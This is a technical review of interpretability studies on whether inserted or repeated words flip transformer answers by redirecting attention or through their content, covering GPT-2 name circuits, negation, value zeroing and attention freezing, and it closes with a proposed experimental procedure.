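In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. GPT-2 small is a left-to-right model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. It gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. Their main measure was the logit difference, the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John" just before the final softmax. It averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

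They describe a chain of attention heads, which they number by layer and then by position within the layer:

1. At the second "John", several early heads detect that the name has occurred before. Some attend to the first "John", and others to the word after it.
2. At the last word, "to", heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend mainly to the second "John" and pick up this information. We can call them the inhibition heads.
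3. Their output changes the queries of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which then attend less to "John".
4. Those three heads, the copying heads, attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its score.

The copying heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that they copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

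### Path patching

The third step is the one that matters for our question, because in it one word changes the attention that other words receive. To test this step, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which measures the effect of one part of a network on another along a chosen route. Replacing an inhibition head's output and observing the answer would not be enough, because the output might affect the answer through other routes.

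The method needs a second sentence in which no name is repeated. This sentence follows the same pattern but uses three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". The example below applies the method to an inhibition head and the copying heads' queries.

1. Run the model on both sentences and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again. Give the inhibition head the output it had for the altered sentence, and hold all the other heads at their original outputs.
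3. Record the queries that the copying heads would compute in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more with the recorded queries in the copying heads, and let the rest of the network respond normally.
5. Compare the new logit difference with the original one.

Step 2 holds the other heads fixed, which blocks any route through them. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, can still change, so part of the effect may pass through those layers.

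The new queries belong to the last token, so in a left-to-right model they can't alter the keys or values at "Mary" or the first "John". Any change in what a copying head takes from those two words must therefore come from its attention weights. The two sentences also have the same number of tokens, which rules out dilution and shifts in position. Path patching thus isolates redirected attention at the copying heads.

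Wang and colleagues tried every head as the sender, and the four inhibition heads stood out because each caused a clear drop in the logit difference. When the researchers patched all four together, the copying heads attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

### What the inhibition heads pass on

The inhibition heads might pass on the name "John" or the place where it first appeared. To separate these, Wang and colleagues took the heads' outputs from other sentences, in which they had changed the names, the order of the names, or both. They put these outputs into the original run and measured the logit difference:

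| Information about the name | Original position | Swapped position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Swapped name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative number means the model prefers "John". Swapping the position reversed the preference in every row, but changing the name alone never did. With both swapped, the copying heads attended to the first "John" and copied it, and the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

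The second "John" therefore works largely as a pointer to the first. Most of its effect remains when the inhibition heads carry the position where the name first appeared but not which name it was. The model has to process the word to detect the repetition, so its content matters in the early layers. But by the time the copying heads act, that content mainly affects where they attend.

This experiment is less precise than path patching, because the replaced outputs could also affect the answer through routes other than the copying heads' queries. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that redirected attention can reverse a real model's answer.

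### Adding a sentence

The comparisons so far replaced names, but Wang and colleagues also tried inserting a sentence. In one passage, John and Mary go to the store, and in the next sentence John gives someone a bottle of milk. Between the two sentences they added "Mary had a good day", so that both names occur twice. The model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of these passages, up from 0.7%, and the average probability of the right name fell from 49% to 36%.

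In a control edit, the added sentence mentioned the other name. With "John had a good day" in the middle, the model made the mistake only 0.4% of the time, and the probability of "Mary" rose to 59%. So the length of the added sentence can't explain the errors.

The extra "Mary" made the model less likely to write "Mary", so the model wasn't simply favoring the name it had seen more often. A natural explanation is that the extra name redirected attention, since the inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary". But GPT-2 small also has heads that lower the score of whichever name they attend to, and these could contribute directly. Wang and colleagues didn't trace the routes in these longer passages and acknowledge that they don't fully understand them.

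### When the copying heads are missing

Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three copying heads with their averages over sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, much less than expected if those heads produced the answer. Other heads, which had contributed little before, took over the copying.

The proposed full mechanism consists of 26 attention heads. When the outputs of all other heads were replaced with their averages, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. A stricter test removes the same heads from both the full model and this reduced one, then checks whether the two still behave alike. A search found sets of heads whose removal made the two models' logit differences diverge by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect. The proposed mechanism therefore omits some heads that can take over when others are removed.

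*MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, August 2026) repeated parts of the study to demonstrate a software package. It confirmed that the three copying heads push the prediction toward the right name and that two other heads push against it. Patching the route from the inhibition heads to each copying head's query reduced the logit difference by 28.9% for 9.9 and 22.8% for 10.0, measured as a share of the gap between the original and altered sentences. The result did not hold for the third copying head, 9.6, where the logit difference rose by 4.9%.

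Patching the copying heads' values instead had no measurable effect. This agrees with the original account, but we should expect it anyway, because the inhibition heads act at the last token, where their output can't change the values at the earlier names.

Averaging out the three copying heads moved the logit difference from 3.484 to 3.520, so Bayat Makou and colleagues did not find the heads necessary. This fits with the original study, which found backup heads. A head may well do the copying in a normal run even if another can replace it, so researchers who block a shift of attention and see the same answer can't conclude that the shift played no part.

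### Other models and another task

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found the same kind of mechanism in the larger GPT-2 Medium. But the most important head in that model attended to the second "John" and directly lowered the score of "John", which is content use. The same word in the same sentence can therefore change the prediction both directly and by shifting attention, and the relative importance of the two routes may differ between models.

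They also tested the inhibition heads on a task without names. The model read a list such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and had to give the colour of one object. It always chose a colour from the list but was right only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active, but they attended to right and wrong colours alike.

Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads to attend to the wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 81.5%, and the copying heads' attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average. When they did the same to the head that directly lowers scores, accuracy reached 93.7%. They had to know the right answer to do this, so it isn't a practical way to improve the model, but it shows that changing what some heads attend to can change what later heads attend to and correct the answer. One of the inhibition heads also affected the scores directly, but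 not enough to explain the improvement.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random seed. All six completed the name sentences correctly at least 98.9% of the time. The researchers looked for the smallest set of heads in each model whose outputs, when replaced with those from another sentence, would change the answer to match that sentence more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and each of the other models needed two.

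He et al. counted attention heads and did not separate the effects of attention from those of content, so the models may still use the same routes. But their result is a reason not to assume that a flip traced in one model happens the same way in another model that gives the same answers.

### Patching a single direction

A head's output contains several kinds of information, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction in a vector. They run the model on another input, measure how far the vector extends along that direction, and make the original vector extend equally far. This should isolate one piece of information, such as the position of the repeated name, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this method can mislead.

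Their example is a tiny network that turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is just x. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero. When x is 1, patching along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally, using an input of 5, changes the numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. The patch changes the output only by activating the second number, which is never active in normal use, so the result only appears to show where the network stores its input.

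They found a similar effect, which they call an illusion, in GPT-2 small. Patching one direction in a feed-forward layer between the inhibition and copying heads lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer raised it by 8%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion". They point out that the test for an illusion would also classify the third number in the tiny network as one, although everyone agrees that this number carries the input. They add that the patch in the feed-forward layer flipped at most 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

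The dispute matters less for the attention route. Makelov and colleagues also patched the running vector at the last token, which collects the outputs of all earlier layers and supplies the copying heads' queries. Patching along one direction there lowered the logit difference by 140.7% and flipped 74.8% of answers. When they removed the part of that direction that doesn't feed into the copying heads' queries, patching still lowered the logit difference by 127.5%.

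They also picked the direction that most affected the copying heads' attention to one name over the other, without using the model's answers. Patching it lowered the logit difference by 111.5%, enough to reverse the average preference, and flipped 45.1% of answers. This strongly supports the query route, although other heads and layers can also read that direction.

### Inserting "not"

In the second case, the edit is a real insertion. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions and unfinished sentences. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" becomes "What is not the capital of Spain?", and any city except Madrid is a reasonable answer. Their 105,048 pairs of original and negated prompts cover facts, logical reasoning and questions about images.

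They tested six open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. When a model had answered a question correctly, adding a negation changed its answer in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, depending on the model. Otherwise it repeated the answer, for example by naming Madrid as a city that is not the capital of Spain. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. When they changed the answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

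To trace the successful changes, Yoon and colleagues mainly used Gemma 3-12B and 1,540 pairs. They divided each prompt into groups of words and calculated what each group contributed to a later position through attention:

contribution of a group = Σₕ Wₕ (Σₛ αₛvₛ)

Here s runs over the tokens in the group and h over the heads, α is an attention weight, v is a value, and Wₕ is the head's final transformation. They then replaced one group's contribution in the negated prompt with the same group's contribution in the original prompt, four layers at a time.

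To measure the effect, they took the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the old one, and calculated how far the patch moved this gap back towards its original value. If the gap is −3 for the original question and +1 for the negated one, a patch that lowers it to 0.4 has reversed 15% of the change. These were the largest effects for each route:

| Route | Layers | Change reversed |
|---|---|---|
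| "not" to "the capital of" | 8–11 | 15.1% |
| "the capital of" to the last token | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| Other words to the last token | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| "Spain" to the last token | 28–31 | 15.6% |
| "not" to the last token | – | 1.3% |

The last token got almost nothing that mattered by attending directly to "not". The word seems to act mainly by changing the vectors of other words, such as "the capital of", which then influence the last token. The model is still using the content of "not", since that content reaches the last token through the other words' values. A researcher who looked only at the last token's attention to "not" would badly underestimate the word's effect.

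The percentages come from separate experiments, and the routes can overlap, so we can't add them up or treat them as consecutive steps in one mechanism.

### Weights, values or both

The route from "Spain" is the best candidate for redirected attention, but Yoon and colleagues state that the patch's effect may reflect changed attention, changed values "or both". Each contribution is the product of weights and values, and the patch replaces that product. For example, a contribution falls by three-quarters if the weight drops from 0.4 to 0.1 and the value stays the same, or if the weight stays at 0.4 and the value shrinks to a quarter of its size.

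Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute the effect mainly to the weights, based on separate interventions on weights and values. In the appendix they cite, they give no figures for those interventions and repeat that the published curve doesn't separate weights from values. The claim may be right, but readers can't yet judge how strong the evidence is.

Some of the paper's own prompts could help separate changes in value from changes in attention. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", "Spain" comes after "not", so its value may change. In "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", the name comes before "not", so its value can't change, and any change in what it contributes must come from the attention weights. Separate results for these prompts would answer the question for at least part of the data.

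Other measurements suggest that the negation does redirect attention. One head in layer 31 gave words like "Spain" 36.3% of its attention in the original prompts and 8.6% after a successful negation. For dilution alone to cause this drop, the negation would have to take about 76% of the head's attention. Other heads attended more to words like "the capital of" after the insertion. Dilution can't explain that increase, because it can only lower the weights of existing words. A control edit such as "What is really the capital of Spain?" would show whether any added word has a similar effect.

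Yoon and colleagues also changed the last token's vector alone. They averaged the change that negation makes to this vector, then subtracted that average from the vector in the negated prompts. In Gemma 3-12B, subtracting it at layer 24 restored the original answer in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% without the intervention. The later attention outputs also moved back towards those for the original question. The values at "Spain" and the other earlier words did not change, so changes in the attention weights probably account for much of that movement. It's less clear how much those changes contributed to the answer, because the later feed-forward layers changed as well. In Llama 3.1-8B, the same intervention at layer 24 had almost no effect on how often the original answer returned.

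### A large shift with a small effect

The head in layer 31 lost about three-quarters of its attention to words like "Spain", but this had little effect on the answer. Restoring what those words had originally contributed through this head reversed only 0.8% of the change in the gap.

Restoring the complete outputs of the five heads with the largest changes in attention reversed 21.4%, compared with 2.1% for random heads from the same layers. These outputs include contributions from every word and reflect changes in values as well as attention weights, so we can't attribute the full 21.4% to redirected attention. Restoring 256 selected neurons in the feed-forward layers reversed slightly more, 24.7%. Those neurons tended to promote particular answers, such as "Paris" among capitals, even when the original answer was different.

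When Gemma 3-12B repeated its answer despite the negation, the layer-31 head's attention to words like "Spain" still fell, from 38.1% to 17.2%. An insertion can therefore redirect a lot of attention without flipping the answer, and the counterfactual test would not cover such a case.

Yoon and colleagues tried to correct these failures by completely removing what words like "Spain" contributed through five heads. The model still repeated its answer 94.9% of the time, but doubling the changes in the 256 neurons lowered this to 58.6%. In this model, reducing attention to the old cue seems to be a modest part of how negation changes an answer.

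### From these sentences to tests of explanations

The repeated name shows that redirected attention can determine a real model's answer. Negation probably involves both redirected attention and a good deal of content use. But we can't use either case to estimate how often redirected attention explains the flips in the counterfactual test, because a repeated name and "not" both change how a reader should use the other words in a sentence. Random insertions such as "ardently" usually don't, so they might redirect attention less often, or only by accident.

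Neither study asked the models to explain their answers, but for the first sentence, a model might have written that John is giving the drink, so Mary must receive it. This explanation would pass the test because it mentions the repeated name, even though the name acted mainly by redirecting attention. Redirected attention therefore doesn't always make a good explanation fail.

Suppose the model answers the negated question with "Paris" and explains that Paris is a capital city. The test would count this explanation as unfaithful because it omits "not", but it does name something the model probably relied on, since some heads paid more attention to "the capital of" after the insertion. The explanation leaves out why the model rejected Madrid and why it chose Paris over every other capital. It may have chosen Paris only because it tends to give that answer to negated questions. Even if we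 knew that "not" had redirected the model's attention, we would still have to check whether the explanation named what the attention shifted to and whether that was enough to produce the answer.

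## Separating use of content from redirected attention

When Yoon and colleagues restored what "Spain" had originally contributed, they changed attention weights and values together. To separate an insertion's effect into content use and redirected attention, a researcher has to change either the values or the weights while holding the other fixed. Methods exist for both, but no known study has applied them to the insertions of the counterfactual test.

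### Blanking a word's value

Deleting a word removes its content but also changes how much attention the other words receive. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* therefore proposes value zeroing, which sets a word's value to zero and leaves its query and key in place. The word keeps its attention weight in that layer but contributes only a zero vector to the attention output.

To measure how much token i draws on token j in one layer, the method sets vⱼ to zero in every head and runs the rest of the layer as usual. If xᵢ is the layer's normal output at token i, and xᵢ(without j) is its output with j's value at zero, the score is the cosine distance between them:

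Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(xᵢ, xᵢ(without j))

The comparison comes at the end of the layer, so it also reflects the small network that follows attention and the earlier vector each token carries forward.

The researchers tested the method on grammatical agreement, where one word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", they hid "do" and had BERT choose between "do" and "does". Here the deciding word is "pictures", so a good measure should give it a high score. They used 4,276 such sentences, keeping half for testing. BERT chose correctly 96% of the time before extra training on the task and 99% afterwards.

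Value zeroing gave the decisive words more of the total score than the other methods did, while raw attention weights did worse than random numbers. In a second test, the researchers measured how easily a simple classifier could read "singular" or "plural" from the vector at the hidden word in each layer. This tended to be easier in layers where value zeroing gave the decisive word a higher score (a correlation of 0.65 before the extra training). For raw attention weights, the correlation was only 0.10.

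The third test compared each method's scores with how much the right answer's probability dropped when the researchers blanked out a word in the input. Value zeroing did best again, but its correlations were only 0.26 before the extra training and 0.31 after. Redirected attention may partly explain why they were so low, since blanking out an input word changes the attention weights and value zeroing doesn't. But the researchers also had to combine scores from 12 layers into one, which could lower the correlations on its own.

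### Swapping a value or blocking a word

In *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) replaced words' values with realistic ones rather than zero, which is an unusual value for a word to have. They made a gender-reversed version of each of a set of Wikipedia biographies, changing "actor" to "actress" and "he" to "she". They then ran the original text with one word's value taken from the reversed version, and measured how far the probability of the correct final pronoun fell. BERT relied mostly on the first gendered word in the text, and GPT-2 on the last.

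Amirzadeh and colleagues swapped values because swapping the whole word would also have changed the attention pattern. Both they and Atanasova and colleagues describe this as confounding. In the example of the man in the suit, we could give "blue" the value that "new" would have had in its place. If the model then went back to its old answer, the flip depended on what "blue" passed on from that layer.

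Neither method holds attention fixed beyond the layer where it intervenes, so zeroing or swapping a value in layer 3 can still change the attention weights in layer 4.

Blocking attention to a word, as Kukreja and colleagues did with irrelevant text, is a cruder alternative because it removes both the word's content and its dilution of attention to other words. In *Back to the Question* (2026), blocking the text's attention to irrelevant images in the middle layers of a vision-language model repaired 47% of the answers that those images had spoiled, and blocking every connection from the images repaired 56%. Most of the repairable damage therefore passed through the text's vectors, but these figures don't separate the effect of the images' content from the effect of the attention they took.

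### Holding attention fixed

The opposite approach freezes the attention weights and lets the values change. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, did this in six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, on 78 tasks that included grammatical agreement, sentiment, facts about cities and sentences with a repeated name. For each pair of inputs, they copied the model's internal state at one word and one layer from the second input into a run on the first, and measured how much the answer changed. They then repeated the copy while keeping every later attention weight the same as in the run without the copy.

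Copying the whole state kept 90% of its effect when attention was frozen, summed over 18,221 combinations of model, task, word and layer. Distributed alignment search is trained to find a single direction in the state to patch. Patching that direction often moved the answer further than copying the whole state did, even though the whole state includes it. Freezing attention removed 58% of this excess. At the 4,300 places where copying the whole state had no clear effect, freezing attention removed 75% of the learned direction's effect.

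In one film review, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer 9% as far as changing the entire input did. The learned direction moved it 86% as far, but 89% of that effect disappeared when attention was frozen. The learned direction made the last word attend to the verb, which changing the input did not do. Anyone who trains a direction to represent "the content of blue" could therefore redirect attention by accident.

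The 90% figure can include effects of redirected attention, because Tanyel and Ayvaz froze only the attention that came after the copied state. The state came from a run in which attention was free to change, so it already included the results of any redirection in earlier layers. The figure therefore doesn't show that edits work almost entirely through content. At the last token of the last layer, for example, there is no later attention to freeze, so copying the state there keeps its full effect however the model arrived at that state.

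They also did not test word insertions. Their pairs replaced words or whole sentences, and the patched run always used the first text, so every attention weight had a counterpart. The share of the effect that passed through attention also varied by task. For the learned directions, freezing removed a median of 57% to 72% of the effect, depending on the model, on tasks about sentences with a missing object and about words such as "ever", which need a word like "no" before them. On agreement tasks, it removed 16% to 26%.

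### Restoring attention after persuasive text

An experiment on persuasion comes closer to an insertion. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions with four options and put a passage arguing for a wrong option before the list. In the comparison prompt, a neutral sentence replaced the passage. They studied questions on which the passage switched the model from the right answer to the wrong one the passage supported.

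In Llama 3, the attention head with by far the largest effect copied whichever option it attended to. Replacing this head's complete output with its output from the neutral prompt raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 47.3 percentage points. Restoring only its attention weights, while keeping the values from the persuasive prompt, raised it by 42.1 points, or 89% as much.

They also traced what had changed the attention weights. Earlier heads responded to keywords in the passage, such as the name of the wrong answer, by altering the vectors of the option tokens. This made the wrong option's keys a better match for the last token's query. When the researchers altered those earlier heads but held the later heads' attention fixed, most of the effect on the answer disappeared. The passage's content therefore affected the answer mainly by changing which option the later heads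 attended to.

This is strong evidence that added text can flip an answer by redirecting attention. But the task makes this unusually easy, because the answer is a label printed in the prompt, and an attention head can produce it by attending to the right option and copying the label. In natural language inference, the model has to work out how two sentences are related, and copying a word from the input may not be enough.

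A memory task gave the opposite result. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026), models had to judge whether a letter matched one they had seen earlier, with other letters in between. Sharpening attention hardly improved their ability to tell matches from non-matches, while removing the content of the other letters improved it substantially. According to the paper, many heads in many layers had already written that content into the vector used for the decision, so sharpening one head removed only that head's small contribution. Seeing no change after correcting one head's attention therefore doesn't rule out redirected attention in other heads.

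### Why a head attends where it does

Freezing attention can show that the attention weights mattered, but not why they changed. Attribution graphs, which show how a model's features influence one another and its answer, have the same gap. A feature is a direction in the model's vectors that researchers can interpret, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". The original version of these graphs treated every attention weight as a constant to keep the calculation linear.

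*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what this leaves out. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The old graph correctly showed a strong link from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it didn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" instead of another word.

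In the example of the man in the suit, suppose "blue" made the model attend to "black", and the content of "black" then produced the answer. A graph with fixed attention would contain a link from "black" to the answer but no link for the effect of "blue" on the attention on "black", so the redirected attention would look like ordinary use of "black".

Kamath and colleagues fill this gap by splitting the attention score itself. If the vector at the attending token is a sum of features fₘ with strengths aₘ, and the vector at the other token is a sum of features gₙ with strengths bₙ, the score is, apart from constants and a remainder that the features don't capture:

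score = Σₘ Σₙ aₘbₙ (fₘᵀ W gₙ)

W combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term belongs to one pair of features, so we can see which pairs raised the score. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the features on "Sally" that represent the name of an aunt or uncle were important. When the researchers removed these features from the keys alone, the model suggested generic aunts' names instead.

Their banana example resembles the suit more closely. Asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, the model answered "Yes", and with "red" in place of "yellow" it answered "No". Information from "banana" fed into both answers, but through different heads. One group attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another when it didn't. The researchers changed the colour feature from yellow to red only in the queries of these heads. The first group then attended less to "banana" and the second group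 more, and the answer flipped to "No". So a colour word can change an answer by determining which heads attend to a noun already in the prompt.

These few worked examples don't show how common the route is. The method also explains a word's score but not its weight, which depends on every other word's score too, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look for important competitors by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) offers another way to find the directions in queries and keys whose match produces a high score, such as those for categories of meaning. Either method could suggest why "blue" drew attention to "black", but a researcher would still have to undo that attention to learn whether it caused the flip.

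### Five runs for one flip

The following procedure is a proposal for a flip caused by an inserted word. It combines value zeroing with restored attention.

1. Run the original text and record all the attention weights.
2. Run the edited text and confirm that the answer flips.
3. Run the edited text again with the inserted word's values at zero.
4. Run the edited text with its normal values, but give the old words the attention weights they had in the first run. The inserted word keeps its weight from the second run.
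5. Run the edited text with both changes.

We can try this on the earlier example, where a single head attends to words A and B, with values of +1 and −1. The label flips if the head's output falls below 0.3. The first three columns show the three versions of the inserted word C. In the last column, C receives no attention at this head, but an earlier layer has used C's content to change A's value from +1 to 0.

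| Run | C is empty | C redirects | C has content | C has changed A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2. Edited | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3. C's value at zero | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 4. Old weights restored | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| 5. Both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

When C has content, zeroing its value raises the output to 0.25, but the label stays flipped because dilution is enough to keep the output below 0.3. Restoring only the attention weights also leaves the label flipped, because C still contributes −0.50. Restoring the old label requires both changes. A researcher who stopped after the third run might wrongly conclude that the model had not used C's content.

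When C redirects attention, zeroing its value at this head has almost no effect, because C has almost no weight here. Its effect arose in an earlier layer. If C swapped the scores of A and B by passing on its value in that layer, zeroing the value there would return the output to 0.50. If C swapped them by moving the other words to new positions, zeroing its value would not restore the output in any layer.

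In the last column, the label stays flipped even in the fifth run. This means the old words' values have changed, so the researcher has to repeat the test in earlier layers.

The fourth run reverses both dilution and redirection. To separate them, we could leave C's share of attention unchanged and restore only the original proportions in which the old words split the rest. The outputs in the four columns would then be 0.25, 0.50, −0.25 and −0.25. Only the label that flipped through redirected attention flips back, so this version is the better test of the doubt Atanasova and colleagues raised.

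### Where the procedure runs into trouble

An inserted word isn't in the original run, so we have no original figures for the attention it should receive from other words or give to them. The procedure leaves both as they were in the edited run. This choice matters most if "blue" has gathered information from "black". The value of "blue" then includes some of the content of "black", and zeroing that value removes that content along with the content of "blue".

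Restoring the full weights also makes the total weight exceed 1. In the third column, A and B get back 0.75 and 0.25 while C keeps 0.50, for a total of 1.50. The head's output is then no longer an average of values, and later layers may receive a vector longer than any they normally process. Restoring only the proportions avoids this, which is another reason to prefer it.

A control word would solve much of both problems. We could compare "a blue suit" with "a new suit" instead of "a suit", provided that "new" has the same number of tokens as "blue" and doesn't flip the answer. Every position would then have a counterpart, so the full set of attention weights from one run would fit the other. The neutral sentence in the persuasion experiment served a similar purpose, and the study of repeated names also compared sentences of equal length. However, we would only learn why "blue" has a different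 effect from "new", and would miss any effect that the two words share, such as shifting the positions of later words.

The result can also depend on the order of the steps. In the third column, zeroing adds 0.50 to the output and restoring the weights adds 0.25, whichever comes first. But the label returns only after both changes, so the second change seems responsible, whichever it is. In a whole network, the effects on the output may not simply add together. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) splits the change in a head's output in the same way as the earlier algebra, which involves the same choice of order.

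Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) deal with this by averaging over both orders in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, a study of how the worked examples in a prompt influence one another. They took the queries and keys from either a normal run or one in which the examples could not attend to each other, did the same for the values, and tested all four combinations. The queries and keys usually accounted for more of the improvement than the values, and did so more consistently.

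If F(a, c) is the outcome, with a and c equal to 1 when the attention and the content come from the edited run, the share of attention is:

½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

In the earlier invented figures for the suit, the probability of "contradiction" was 0.10 with neither route, 0.40 with only the new focus, 0.30 with only the content of "blue", and 0.80 with both. The formula gives 0.40 to attention and 0.30 to content, which add up to the total effect of 0.70. This is a fair way to get one number for each route, but it hides the 0.20 that required both, because it splits that amount equally between them. A study should publish all four probabilities as well.

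The choice of layers is harder to settle, because zeroing the inserted word's values in every layer blocks both routes. "Blue" could then neither feed into the answer nor, apart from the effects of dilution and position, draw attention to "black". The old answer would return whichever route had changed it.

We learn more by starting the zeroing at different depths. Suppose the old answer returns if we zero the values from layer 1 onwards, but not if we start at layer 12. The content that mattered must have left "blue" before layer 12. We could then leave the values unchanged and restore the old words' proportions from layer 12 onwards. If the old answer returned, the flip depended on redirected attention in those later layers. Otherwise, the content had probably reached the answer through other words' values, or the redirection had happened earlier. In T5, we would also have to restore the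 decoder's attention to the encoder.

Restoring attention in just a few heads could miss the effect because other heads may compensate. Kamath and colleagues had to alter about 3% to 10% of heads to change the model's answer in the "Aunt Sally" example. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all the other heads. For a first test, it is therefore better to restore every head at once and look for the important ones later.

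All of these runs put the model in states it never reaches in normal use. A zero value or a borrowed set of attention weights may therefore change the answer only because it is unfamiliar to the model. Replacing a value with its average over many texts, or with the value of a control word, should be less disruptive than zero. The researcher should also make the same changes to insertions that did not flip the answer. If restoring the old attention proportions often changes those answers too, then reversing the flips this way is only weak evidence that redirected attention caused them.

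Suppose the control insertions pass this check, and restoring the proportions brings back the old answer in 60 of 200 flips. Redirected attention would then have been necessary for about 30% of the flips, with a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 36%. Some of those 60 might also have needed the inserted word's content. To find out, the researcher would have to count how many of them also returned to the old answer when the word's values were replaced only in the layers after the redirection.
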